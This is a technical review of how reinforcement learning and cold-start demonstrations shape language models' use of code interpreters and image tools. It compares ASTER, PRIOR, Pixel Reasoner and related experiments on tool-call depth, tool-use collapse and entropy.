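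The figure of eight passes won't transfer to other projects, because the useful phase depends on the size of the dataset and the learning rate. Feng and colleagues made two passes and Yu and colleagues five, on different data and with different models. The evidence for the phases also comes from three checkpoints of one model. A suitable checkpoint doesn't guarantee stable RL either. Training quickly collapsed when Cheng and colleagues divided each batch of rollouts into four successive updates, so that the later updates used text from a slightly outdated model. Making a single update per batch largely solved the problem. The finished 30B model scored 99.2% on AIME25 with the interpreter and 89.2% without it, compared with 88.8% for the original model without tools.

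## ASTER: five starting points compared on one model

Most comparisons of demonstrations with zero-RL change several things at once, often including the starting model. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed only how training began. It compared two starts without demonstrations and three with them, tracking accuracy and tool calls during RL with a Python interpreter. Two of the three sets of demonstrations gave no better accuracy than starting without any.

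Every run starts from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Qwen, the Alibaba team that released it, lists both pretraining and post-training on its model card, so it is not a base model. According to the card, it scores 71.2% on the function-calling test BFCL, so it can already write a valid call. In mathematics, however, it made only 0.07 calls per rollout in the test by Cheng and colleagues. The runs without demonstrations therefore test whether RL can get a strong reasoner to use a tool it rarely uses.

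### Interaction collapse

Zhang and colleagues built the experiment around *interaction collapse*, in which a model goes from many-step tool use to one or two shallow checks and moves most of the calculation back into text. They guess that the collapse comes partly from the demonstrations and partly from the optimisation.

The tool-initiation rate can stay the same during interaction collapse. For example, 90% of rollouts might contain a call both before and after training, while the average number of calls in those rollouts drops from ten to one. Detecting the collapse requires measuring tool-call depth, the number of calls in a rollout that uses the tool.

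A late check can catch a slip in arithmetic, but it is much less useful when the underlying reasoning is wrong. Cheng and colleagues give an example from the untrained 30B version of the same model. On a counting problem, the model reasoned in words to 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a count. It then made its only tool call, running a program with the same mistaken assumptions. Integer division dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. The correct answer was 88, which their trained model found by running code throughout its reasoning.

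### The five starts

| Start | Demonstrations before RL | What earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | A correct answer |
| ZeroForceTool | None | A correct answer in a rollout that used the tool |
| ReTool | ReTool's rewritten solutions | A correct answer |
| DemyAgent | End-to-end solutions from Yu and colleagues, who named their own model DemyAgent | A correct answer |
| ASTER | 45,000 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B | A correct answer |

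For the ASTER demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues chose competition problems in English with positive whole-number answers. They kept a solution only if its answer was right and every tool call in it ran successfully. All five starting points had the same RL stage, which used GRPO on about 17,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, at most 50 calls per rollout and a context of 32,000 tokens shared by the prompt, the model's text and the tool's output.

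The three datasets differ greatly in how many tool calls each demonstration contains. Most ReTool and DemyAgent demonstrations have only one or two, and fewer than 2% have more than ten (0.1% in ReTool). In the ASTER dataset, 4,000 of the 45,000 solutions, about 9%, contain nine or more calls, though 22,000 contain at most one.

### How tool use changed during RL

**Zero** made very few tool calls throughout, as the tool-initiation equation predicts for a model that rarely calls the tool and reasons well without it. At 0.07 calls per rollout, no more than 44% of groups of eight would contain a call. Calling the tool also didn't help the untrained model. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026), it averaged 65.0% on five sets of competition problems without the interpreter and 62.6% when the prompt asked it to use one. ToRL's zero-RL runs succeeded, but they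 started from models that already wrote code in 40% of their responses.

**ZeroForceTool** required a tool call for the reward. This got the model to call the interpreter more at first, but it then often fell back to shallow checks instead of using the interpreter to work through a problem.

**ReTool** showed a similar rise and fall, and its accuracy soon levelled off. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, RL after the same kind of demonstrations increased the amount of code almost fivefold. The starting model may explain the difference. Their model scored 26.7% on AIME24 before training, whereas Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scores 76.7% in text alone, so text-only reasoning was a much stronger alternative to code here.

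**DemyAgent** kept making tool calls, settling at about four per rollout, but its accuracy still didn't exceed Zero's. Zhang and colleagues argue that short demonstrations gave the model too little practice with the long chains of calls that hard problems need.

**ASTER** kept making many calls throughout training and was consistently the most accurate.

The DemyAgent result partly conflicts with Yu and colleagues' own experiment, in which a reasoning model did much better in RL after a cold start on their data than without one. Both teams found that the demonstrations kept the model using the tool, but they disagree on whether this improved accuracy. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues added a small reward for each tool call, and the RL settings differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues plot the five runs as curves without stating final scores, so the size of the disagreement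 is hard to judge.

GPT-5 graded the models' planning, coding, error handling and efficiency with tools. All three cold-started models got higher grades than Zero, and ASTER got the highest. The comparison with Zero means little, because the grading criteria don't include whether the answer is right, and they assign the lowest efficiency grades to long manual reasoning, so a model that solves problems well in words will get low grades. The ReTool and DemyAgent runs got higher grades than Zero but were no more accurate.

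The resulting habits differed clearly on an AIME25 problem that asks for the sum of the heights at which a parabola crosses a sawtooth curve. The model from the ReTool start wrote one long program, which crashed on an undefined function name. It then returned to reasoning in text, cited a sum from "earlier" output that no program had produced, and answered wrongly. ASTER's model took 48 turns and answered correctly. Some of its intensive tool use was unnecessary, though, because it had the right sum by turn 15 and spent most of the remaining turns on checks, including tracking down a bug in one of them.

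### Why requiring a call didn't sustain deep use

The reward in ZeroForceTool is an extreme form of the conditional bonus used for image tools. A correct answer without a call earns nothing, so the bonus is effectively the whole reward. Tool-using rollouts earn $C$ on average and the others earn zero, which turns the tool-initiation equation into

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)\,C$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as some rollouts that use the tool succeed. In the idealised model, the tool-initiation rate can then only rise, even if calling the tool makes answers much less accurate. This fits the early increase in calls.

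Depth behaves differently. Divide the tool-using rollouts into *deep* ones, which work through the problem in code, and *shallow* ones, which solve it in text and make one call to check. If $x$ is the deep share of tool-using rollouts, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,(C_{\text{deep}} - C_{\text{shallow}})$$

Shallow and deep rollouts both meet the requirement to call a tool, so it doesn't affect this comparison. A model that is already accurate in text loses little accuracy by adding a check, so $C_{\text{shallow}}$ is high from the start. Deep use has to succeed more often than that while the model is still unpractised at it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of tool-using rollouts are deep and 40% of those succeed, compared with 73% of the shallow ones. In the idealised model, both success rates rise towards 100% as training continues. The deep share therefore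 levels off at 19%, the fraction of initially successful tool-using rollouts that were deep, while the tool-initiation rate keeps climbing towards 100%.

The comment-only code blocks in the DeepEyesV2 pilot came from the same weakness. Demonstrations can change how deep rollouts compare with shallow ones by making the deep ones more common and more successful before RL begins.

### Varying the number of calls in the demonstrations

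The comparison of the five starting points can't show that call density made ASTER's demonstrations better, because the datasets also came from different teacher models and differed in size. ASTER's had 45,000 solutions and DemyAgent's had about 3,000. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the teacher could matter a great deal, since their student model learned much better from GPT-OSS-120B's short snippets than from another teacher's long programs.

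Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment within the ASTER dataset, so the teacher and problem sources stayed the same. They fine-tuned the model on subsets chosen by the number of tool calls in each solution, then gave each version the same RL. Training and testing both used a context of 18,000 tokens. The subset with at most five calls per solution includes the subset with at most one. The update counts below are calculated from the paper's settings of six passes in batches of 128.

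| Calls per demonstration | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning updates | Rank by final AIME25 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | 4,000 | about 190 | 1 |
| Any number | 45,000 | about 2,100 | 2 |
| At most 5 | 37,000 | about 1,700 | 3 |
| At most 1 | 22,000 | about 1,000 | 4 |

The smallest dataset produced the highest accuracy, and accuracy rose with call density across all four runs. Size can't explain ASTER's advantage in the first experiment if 4,000 demonstrations work better than 45,000. This dense subset is also close in size to DemyAgent's data, which removes much of the concern about comparing a large dataset with a small one.

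A small dataset might itself help, because it means less fine-tuning, and Cheng and colleagues found that too many passes made later RL unstable. The other three runs don't fit that explanation, since among them the model with the most updates did best and the one with the fewest did worst. Training on 4,000 randomly chosen solutions from each subset would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this test.

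The problems may differ in difficulty too. GPT-OSS-20B probably needed nine or more calls mainly on harder problems, so the dense subset may also teach the model to keep working for longer. Zhang and colleagues checked difficulty in the main comparison. The starting model solved 92.2% of the problems in one dataset and 88.8% in another in at least three quarters of its attempts. They don't report the same check for the subsets.

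### Entropy and exploration

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $P(j)$ is the probability of token $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j P(j)\ln P(j)$$

Suppose that at some point the model can either open a code block or continue in words. If the two are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If the model has a 99% chance of continuing in words, the entropy is 0.06, and nearly every rollout in a group will do so, leaving GRPO with few code-writing rollouts to compare them with. Papers usually report entropy averaged over all the tokens a model writes.

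Entropy tends to fall during RL as training concentrates probability on successful answers. The run that started from the densest demonstrations kept the highest entropy throughout. ASTER also kept the highest entropy in the five-way comparison, while Zero and ReTool had lower entropy that dropped faster. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dense demonstrations preserve exploration, which lets RL discover better solutions.

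The evidence for that causal chain is only correlational. Training on the smallest subset also takes fewer updates, which could leave the model less certain of its next token and so raise its entropy, whatever the call density. High entropy isn't always useful either, because a model that has begun to write nonsense also has high entropy. A more direct test would hold the demonstrations fixed and change the entropy during RL.

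The number of calls during RL also stayed close to the pattern in each set of demonstrations. This agrees with the idealised tool-initiation equation, in which RL preserves the initial proportions among correct rollouts. The equation explains, without reference to exploration, why sparse demonstrations would lead to sparse tool use. But dense demonstrations don't always protect tool use, as Hu and colleagues report a contrary result with deep ones.

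### Accuracy falls before it rises

Zhang and colleagues used the 4,000 dense demonstrations and two stages of RL for the final recipe. Fine-tuning made the model considerably worse at mathematics. In the table, the untrained models use only text, and the others use the interpreter.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT25 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 76.7% | 72.7% | 48.1% | 43.6% |
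| 4B, after fine-tuning | 62.5% | 54.6% | 43.3% | 27.4% |
| 4B, after RL | 82.3% | 85.0% | 73.3% | 53.9% |
| 4B, after RL, 90,000-token budget | 85.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% | 61.7% |
| 1.7B, untrained | 47.5% | 38.3% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B, after fine-tuning | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 1.7B, after RL | 64.6% | 59.6% | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The 4B model lost 18 points on AIME25 during fine-tuning and then gained 30 during RL. The 1.7B model lost at least half of its score on every test, but still finished well above its original scores. A developer who chose a starting point by testing models straight after fine-tuning would have rejected this one. rStar2-Agent is a more extreme case, since its model solved only one of the 30 AIME24 problems when RL began.

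A drop in overall accuracy doesn't necessarily endanger tool calls, because rollouts that use the tool can still become more accurate relative to those that don't. Zhang and colleagues don't report the two accuracies separately for the fine-tuned model.

Comparing ASTER's 90.0% with the untrained model's 72.7% exaggerates the benefit, because the larger token budget also helps the untrained model. Qwen reports that it scores 81.3% on AIME25 with up to 81,920 tokens of output, and Cheng and colleagues measured 82.5% with 80,000. ASTER's gain is therefore about eight points with similar budgets. With about 30,000 tokens, the gain is about 12 points, or between three and four of the 30 problems. Tool use seems to help most when the token budget is small, probably because a short program can replace a long calculation.

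### Fewer calls, then more

The first RL stage used a context of 18,000 tokens. The average number of calls fell at first and then settled at a lower level, while the share of rollouts with a call and the share of calls that ran successfully both rose gradually. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall as the model dropping redundant calls. The rising accuracy and the end of the decline both support this interpretation. Early in training, however, the call counts alone would have looked much like the start of an interaction collapse.

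In the second stage, ASTER lengthened the context to 32,000 tokens and removed problems that the model had solved in every rollout. Tool calls, response length and accuracy all increased. ASTER attributes this to the longer context, but both changes happened at once, so the increase can't be credited to the context alone. The harder problems that remained may have needed more calls.

The limit on tool calls during RL also affected the model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions from the dense demonstrations, one with at most 10 calls per rollout and one with at most 50, and tested both on AIME25 under different limits.

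| Calls allowed in the test | Trained with up to 10 | Trained with up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| 64 | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| 256 | 77.7% | 83.0% |

The version with the larger training limit did better once it could make at least 16 calls, but with only two calls it scored 40 points below the untrained model working in text. Evidently it depended on the interpreter, or it kept running out of calls halfway through a solution. This dependence may help keep the tool in use during RL, because attempts without it fail more often. But it is a serious drawback if the tool is slow, expensive or sometimes unavailable.

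### Outside tests, and a rival with fewer calls

Hwang and colleagues tested ASTER's finished model with a budget of 32,000 tokens. It scored 84.6% on AIME25, close to the published 85.0%, and averaged 11.1 tool calls per rollout over their five problem sets. QuantumStackOverflow, in *ASTER_4B (Independent Reproduction)*, repeated the training with a reconstructed set of 4,000 demonstrations. The resulting model scored 87.7% on AIME25 and 77.1% on HMMT25 with a context of about 96,000 tokens.

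Both results support the final recipe, but neither repeats the comparison of the five starts. Zhang and colleagues report no spread across random seeds for that comparison, so a second run of each start could change the order. A second run is more likely to overturn the claim that two sets of demonstrations failed to beat Zero than to overturn ASTER's lead, because that claim may rest on small differences. All the runs use one model family, and the five-way comparison covers only one model size. A model that reasons less well in text might benefit more from sparse demonstrations, as ReTool's original 32B model did.

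Hwang and colleagues also trained their own model, THINC, from the same 4B starting point. In their format, the model writes one short plan in words and then does all its reasoning in code. Each of its 12,200 demonstrations had to contain at least three code blocks, compared with ASTER's nine calls. Fine-tuning again lowered average accuracy, to 48.1%, and RL then raised it to 78.1%. The ASTER model averaged 73.8% on the same problems.

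THINC made only 6.1 calls per rollout, a little over half as many as ASTER, but it wrote 349 lines of code to ASTER's 102, or about 57 lines per call compared with nine. The number of calls is a poor measure of how much of its reasoning a model does in code. The two systems differed in teacher, number of demonstrations and RL schedule, although Hwang and colleagues treat them as closely matched apart from the format of their solutions. The margins of error on the two averages are also more than four points each, and they overlap. The result doesn't contradict the finding that dense demonstrations beat sparse ones from the same teacher, but it does suggest that a model can keep relying on its interpreter without learning to call it ten times per problem.

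## Tool use that disappears after a cold start: PRIOR and related results

A cold start doesn't guarantee that tool calls survive RL. In ASTER, the demonstrations with the most calls produced the most accurate model, and tool use stayed close to the pattern in the demonstrations. In a similar comparison by Hu and colleagues on questions about images, the model trained on the demonstrations with the most calls almost stopped using its tools. It ended up nearly as accurate as the others, so the falling call rate may not have been a failure.

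### The same RL after one, a few or many calls

Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct two tools: one that crops and enlarges part of the image, and a Python interpreter that can calculate but has no access to the image. They built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations. Each set has 750 demonstrations that zoom, 750 that run code, and the same 500 that use no tool. The tool-using demonstrations contain one call in the shallow set, two or three in the medium set, and at least four in the deep set.

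Each model was trained for one pass over one of these sets, then for the same 32 GRPO updates. Each update used 512 questions with five rollouts per question, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. A rollout could contain up to eight tool calls and 8,192 tokens. Each model was then tested on 6,431 questions about charts, mathematics and small details in large images, once with the tools and once without them.

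| Demonstrations | Stage | Tool-initiation rate | Calls per tool-using rollout | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (1 call) | Before RL | 67.7% | 1.2 | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| | After RL | 75.0% | 1.3 | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Medium (2–3 calls) | Before RL | 58.5% | 4.0 | 47.4% | 62.1% |
| | After RL | 20.8% | 3.0 | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Deep (4 or more) | Before RL | 50.6% | 5.6 | 43.5% | 63.5% |
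| | After RL | 5.4% | 6.3 | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The final accuracies with tools differ by less than 1.5 points, so accuracy alone would not show that one model used tools on three in four questions and another on about one in nineteen.

This is tool-use collapse, not the interaction collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe. After RL, the deep model rarely used tools, but when it did, it still made about six calls on the test questions.

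The two accuracy columns suggest that the deep model stopped calling tools because the calls lowered its accuracy. Before RL, it scored 20 points lower with tools than without them, so it could have gained 20 points just by not calling them. RL raised its score with tools by 22.8 points and its score without them by only 5.4, so most of the improvement with tools came from avoiding calls that hurt its accuracy.

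### How much of the fall the equation explains

The tool-initiation equation predicts that tool use will fall whenever rollouts with a tool call are less accurate than rollouts without one. Hu and colleagues don't compare the predicted rates with their results, so the estimates here are not from their paper. These estimates assume that rollouts without a call are as accurate as the model is when it has no tools.

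For the deep set before RL, overall accuracy is 43.5%, the tool-initiation rate is 50.6%, and tool-free accuracy is 63.5%. Rollouts with a tool must then have been right about 24% of the time. The formula for the final rate gives 28%, but that is the limit under endless training. To compare the models at the accuracy they actually reached, let $k$ be the factor by which the odds of a correct answer grew. The predicted rate is then

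$$I = I_0\,\frac{kC_0 + 1 - C_0}{kA_0 + 1 - A_0}$$

The deep model's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 66.2%, which makes $k$ about 2.55 and the predicted rate 41%.

| Demonstrations | Estimated accuracy with a call, before RL | Predicted rate, endless training | Predicted rate at the accuracy reached | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 59% | 68% | 68% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 37% | 46% | 54% | 20.8% |
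| Deep | 24% | 28% | 41% | 5.4% |

The equation puts the three sets in the right order but greatly underestimates how far they move apart. The assumption about tool-free accuracy can't be the main reason, because even if every rollout with a call had been wrong at the start, the equation would still leave the deep model's rate at 30% by the time its accuracy reached 66.2%.

Pooling many questions into one calculation explains some of the gap. Suppose that on 65% of questions the deep model is right 95% of the time without a tool and 36.7% of the time with one, and that on the other 35% it is right 5% of the time without a tool and never with one. If it calls a tool equally often in both groups, its average accuracy with and without a tool matches the real figures. Calculating the two groups separately lowers the limit under endless training from 28% to 18%, but lowers the prediction at the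 accuracy the model reached only from 41% to 36%.

Shared parameters, which the equation leaves out, are a more likely explanation for the rest. A small change to the weights can make tool calls less likely on thousands of questions at once, whereas learning to answer more of them correctly takes much longer. This fits the speed of the fall in a longer run from the deep set, where the rate dropped from 59.8% to 12.3% in the first eight updates. A direct test would train the model only on questions where its tool calls do harm, then measure whether it also stops making them on other questions.

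### Short reasoning before each call

Hu and colleagues propose that the deep demonstrations taught poor tool use because they contained little *pre-call reasoning*, the text a model writes immediately before a tool call. The shallow set averages 623 tokens of this reasoning per call, the medium set 302 and the deep set 161. For interpreter calls, the averages are 991, 423 and 134.

One chart question shows how this could matter. It requires the total revenue from four generations of mobile network. The model trained on the deep set made its mistake before the call, taking the revenue from 4G alone, 540, as the total, so its program ran but divided by the wrong number. A model trained on demonstrations with longer pre-call reasoning first added all four revenues to get 815, and its program computed the correct answer of 92.02%.

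Comparing the three sets can't establish this cause, because Hu and colleagues kept the demonstrations at similar lengths, about 800 to 930 trained tokens on average. Demonstrations with more calls therefore had less room for reasoning before each call and for the final reasoning and answer, which make up 29% of the text in the shallow set and 11% in the deep set.

Between the start and end of RL training, the reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens in the deep model's rollouts that still used tools, and from 306 to 391 in the medium model's. The better-reasoned calls may have succeeded and therefore survived, or the models may have kept calling tools mainly on harder questions, which need more reasoning anyway.

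### Selecting demonstrations by their reasoning

A better test is to rank the deep demonstrations by the average amount of reasoning before each tool call and keep the highest-ranked ones. Hu and colleagues kept either the top 320, which supplied a quarter of the original training tokens, or the top 720, which supplied half. They repeated the smaller sets so that every model trained on a similar number of tokens over 50 updates, then applied the same RL to each model. They also made several comparison sets.

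| Demonstrations from the deep set | Accuracy with tools after RL |
|---|---|
| All | 66.24% |
| Half with the longest pre-call reasoning | 67.92% |
| Quarter with the longest pre-call reasoning | 69.75% |
| Random quarter | 66.67% |
| Random quarter with a matched mix | 68.39% |
| Quarter with the most reasoning in total | 65.15% |
| The longest-reasoning half, with pre-call reasoning cut short | 65.85% |

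The matched quarter was chosen to resemble the longest-reasoning quarter in sources, tools, number of calls and overall length, without regard to pre-call reasoning. It achieves about 60% of that quarter's 3.5-point gain over the full set, so much of the gain came from the kinds of demonstration the filter happened to select.

Pre-call reasoning itself can account for at most the remaining 1.4 points, and even that is uncertain. Over three training seeds, the full deep set averaged 67.5% (standard deviation 1.1 points) and the longest-reasoning quarter averaged 69.6% (standard deviation 0.2), which is good evidence that the filtered set beats the full one. The matched quarter has only one reported score, so its smaller deficit could be noise. Filtering also raised the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 72.7% to 74.4%, but that test had no matched quarter.

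Ranking demonstrations by total reasoning did worse than selecting them at random. A demonstration with many calls and a brief remark before each can rank high while containing little explanation of why any one call is needed.

For the truncation test, Hu and colleagues took the half of the examples with the longest reasoning and removed about half of the text before each call. They kept the opening sentences and the last one, and left the questions, calls, results and answers unchanged. The model made twice as many passes over the shortened set, so it saw a similar amount of pre-call reasoning overall. Accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, from 67.9% to 65.9% overall. This is the most direct evidence for their hypothesis, because the tasks and calls stayed the same. But the cuts also left gaps in the argument, so the drop may have come from disjointed reasoning rather than short reasoning.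 The extra passes also repeated the calls and answers more often.

### Better calls, but still few of them

After RL, access to tools raised the longest-reasoning model's accuracy by 1.18 points and lowered the full-set model's by 2.66 points. The direction was the same on all five benchmarks. Without tools, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 68.6% and 68.9%, so filtering changed what the model did when it had tools but not its ability to answer without them.

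The loss of 2.66 points (171 questions) is surprisingly large for a model that used tools on only 5.4% of questions (about 346). If tool calls caused the whole loss, they must have led to a net loss of correct answers on about half of the questions where the model made them. But calls may not have caused all of it, because Ma and colleagues also count correct answers that a model loses when a tool is available but not called.

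Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge samples of tool use on MathVista and WeMath, two sets of mathematics questions with images. After RL, the longest-reasoning model used the interpreter's output correctly 71.3% of the time on MathVista and 84.2% on WeMath, compared with 41.9% and 58.5% for the full-set model. Its first call was judged justified less often than the full-set model's on MathVista (46.9% against 62.5%) but more often on WeMath (43.8% against 18.2%). Hu and colleagues hypothesize that pre-call reasoning teaches a model when a tool is useful, but these judgements are better evidence that it helps the model make suitable calls and use the results.

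Filtering didn't prevent the early loss of tool use. In the training rollouts, the tool-initiation rate fell from 57.2% to 5.6% for the model trained on the longest-reasoning quarter and from 62.3% to 8.0% for the model trained on the full set. The rates diverged only when training continued to 64 updates, where the first model's rate recovered to 19.1% and the second's fell to 0.12%. The recovery brought no gain in accuracy, which was 69.8% after 32 updates and 69.4% after 64.

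Among the Qwen2.5-VL-7B models, the medium one with its tools removed had the highest overall accuracy, at 70.6%. That result comes from a single run, and its lead over the longest-reasoning quarter with tools is less than a percentage point. Still, on these benchmarks, tools were of little benefit to a model that could answer without them.

### Why deep demonstrations worked in ASTER

The dense demonstrations in ASTER and the deep ones in PRIOR both hurt performance at first. ASTER's 4B model lost 18 points on AIME25 during fine-tuning, and PRIOR's model trained on deep demonstrations scored 20 points lower with its tools than without them. Several differences between the experiments could explain why tool use survived in ASTER but not in PRIOR.

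The first difference is how much the tool could help. ASTER's final model scored about 12 points higher on AIME25 than its starting model using text alone. Many of the image questions need no tool, and the largest overall gain from tool access was 1.2 points. Practice with tool calls could therefore improve results much more in ASTER.

Second, ASTER gave its model more space, allowing up to 50 calls and a context of 18,000 tokens, later 32,000. The image model was limited to eight calls and 8,192 tokens. Its deep version already averaged 5.6 calls when it used a tool, so it probably sometimes ran out of space before it could recover from a mistake.

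Hu and colleagues suggest the third explanation. They held the length of a demonstration roughly constant, so extra calls displaced reasoning. Zhang and colleagues selected demonstrations by number of calls without fixing their length, so a solution with nine calls could also be long. They don't report pre-call reasoning, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

A fourth difference, which neither paper discusses, is the share of demonstrations without tools. They make up a quarter of every set in PRIOR, and the deep model answered directly in about half of its rollouts before RL, so GRPO had many accurate tool-free rollouts to reinforce. Every demonstration in ASTER's dense set uses the tool at least nine times. If a model with the same accuracies as the deep one had called a tool in 99% of its rollouts, the equation's limit would be 97% instead of 28%. The tool would stay in use because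 direct answers were rare, whether or not it helped.

Training on ASTER's dense demonstrations with shorter reasoning before each tool call would distinguish between some of these explanations, as would training on the deep image set with several times as many tokens per demonstration.

### A zoom tool that fades while accuracy rises

The collapse in PRIOR began immediately after a short cold start. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) saw the same collapse in a model with much more training in tool use. They started from Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct that had already gone through fine-tuning and RL with a zoom tool, which it calls by writing a "grounding" tag and the coordinates of a box. They continued its RL on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a person in a photograph is facing.

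The tool-initiation rate fell from about 20% to about 2% by step 80, while accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 3D spatial reasoning, rose from 54.5% to 59.2%.

Kim and colleagues tested several possible causes. Rollouts with a tool are longer, and GRPO can favour short ones, so they used a version of the loss that reduces this bias and excluded rollouts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as wrong. Tool use still collapsed. It also collapsed on a different set of 6,000 questions, where the rate started near 40%, so the small dataset was not the cause. They don't report accuracy separately for rollouts with and without the tool, a comparison needed for the tool-initiation equation.

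They then changed the training in four ways.

| Training | Final tool-initiation rate | Accuracy on 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool forbidden throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for a correct answer with a tool call | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, tool forbidden throughout | 0% | 57.8% |

With the bonus, the model used the tool in every rollout but gained only 0.7 points. At step 40, it made roughly three times as many crops per question as the model without the bonus, but its crops of the same image overlapped just as much, so it was cropping the same places more often.

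Their remedy rewards the model for staying uncertain about its next token, which makes its rollouts more varied. The weight of this term depends on the current average entropy $H_t$:

$$\lambda_t = 0.03\,\max(0.9 - H_t,\ 0)$$

At an entropy of 0.5 the weight is 0.012, and it is zero once entropy reaches 0.9. A fixed weight either had no meaningful effect or caused repetitive or mixed-language text. With the adaptive weight, crops overlapped less and accuracy reached 62.9%, but the model still gradually stopped using the tool.

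Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool works as scaffolding, meaning that early crops help the model learn and it keeps the benefit after it stops cropping. The best evidence is the five-point gap between the two runs with the entropy term, because varied rollouts helped only when the tool was available. Applying the term for just the first 60 steps also gave 62.5%. The 1.1-point drop from forbidding the tool under ordinary RL is weaker evidence, since the paper reports only one score per run. The 62.9% is also the best score that run reached during training, so it slightly overstates the run's performance.

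Only the entropy term raised the score on a separate test of depth and distance, from 77.6% before this training to 78.8%. Ordinary RL lowered it to 76.7% and the bonus lowered it to 74.5%. With a different agent, more tools and questions about medical images, the entropy term again scored highest, at 48.8%, compared with 47.2% for the bonus and 46.3% for ordinary RL.

### When the loss closes off a later gain

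Comparing a model's accuracy with and without its tools shows whether the tools help it now. By that test, stopping tool calls was the right outcome for PRIOR's deep model. The test can't show whether the model would have learned to use the tools well with more practice. Finding that out requires a second run that keeps the model using them.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared RL with and without a cold start in *Pixel Reasoner*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,500 demonstrations, 5,500 of which showed zooming into images or selecting video frames. Under ordinary RL, the tool-initiation rate then fell from about 55% to zero in 240 updates. A run that skipped the demonstrations started near 20% and also fell to zero, so the cold start only delayed the loss of tool use.

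Their remedy is a curiosity bonus. If the model uses a tool in fewer than a share $H$ of its rollouts on a question, each rollout that does use one earns an extra $\alpha(H - I)$, whether or not its answer is right. A separate penalty discourages too many calls. Adding the bonus to the tool-initiation equation, which Su and colleagues don't do, gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)\big[C - D + \alpha\max(H - I,\ 0)\big]$$

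While the tool still lowers accuracy, the rate settles where the bonus offsets the loss. With invented values of $H = 30\%$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a tool that lowers accuracy by ten points, the rate would settle at 10%. It can rise past $H$ only once $C$ exceeds $D$, so the bonus keeps the tool in use until the model has learned to benefit from it.

The real run followed this pattern. Tool use fell for about 50 updates and stayed level for about 150 more, while rollouts with a tool remained less accurate than those without. After roughly 200 updates the model began to benefit from the tool, and its use climbed to about 80%. The final model averaged 77.5% on four benchmarks, against 75.0% for the run without the bonus. Abandoning the tool was reasonable at every early step, but it led to a lower final score. Some of the 2.5-point difference could come from better tool-free perception, because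 the comparison is between whole training runs.

Some of the demonstrations contained a deliberate mistake, such as a crop of the wrong region, followed by a correction. When Su and colleagues left these out, the model called tools often enough to earn the bonus, but a growing share of the calls failed and it answered from text anyway. It averaged 72.9%, less than the model that had stopped calling tools.

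Keeping a tool in use doesn't always improve accuracy later. Kim and colleagues tried the same curiosity bonus on spatial questions. Tool use reached nearly 100% within 20 steps, but accuracy improved only slightly. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Su and colleagues chose many questions that depend on a small detail, which a crop can enlarge, but a crop of one object shows little about its position relative to another.

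### Losing the calls without losing the benefit

A model can also stop needing a tool because it has learned to do the tool's work. *Tool-to-Self* trained the same cold-started model by RL twice, once with image tools and once without. In the run with tools, the advantage of having them peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and then shrank to 3.6. The model's score kept rising for a while after the peak, but its accuracy without tools was catching up.

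Whether this is possible depends on the image the model receives. Vision-language models usually shrink large images before processing them, which can erase small text. *Tool-to-Self* reran each tool on the reduced image. If the tool still produced what was needed for the right answer, the evidence had survived, and the model could in principle learn to find it alone. Among questions where the evidence survived, the share that the model learned to solve in the run with tools, but left unsolved in the run without them, peaked at 19% and later fell to 14%. Where the evidence had not survived, the share stayed near 2%.

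Losing a zoom tool can therefore hurt a model's ability to read tiny labels without affecting its ability to read large ones. Giving the model a higher-resolution image made questions about tiny labels almost as learnable as questions about large ones.

A high call rate doesn't prove that tools help, either. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four task families and found little evidence that tool access consistently let them solve more questions. The agents made many of their calls on questions they could already answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models and found that some called a tool without using what it returned, while others used the results but planned their calls badly. Outside vision, *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that tools helped most when a model needed them and could do harm when it didn't.

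RL can also raise the call rate after a cold start when the task rewards tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools*, a model fine-tuned on tool use went from less than one working call per rollout to about one during RL on Countdown, a number puzzle, and its accuracy rose too. *ToolVision* (2026) tries to raise the call rate selectively. It measures which questions the model can solve without tools before RL, then gives extra weight to successful tool use where tools clearly help. It doesn't penalize correct direct answers, so calls can fade on easy questions without fading everywhere.

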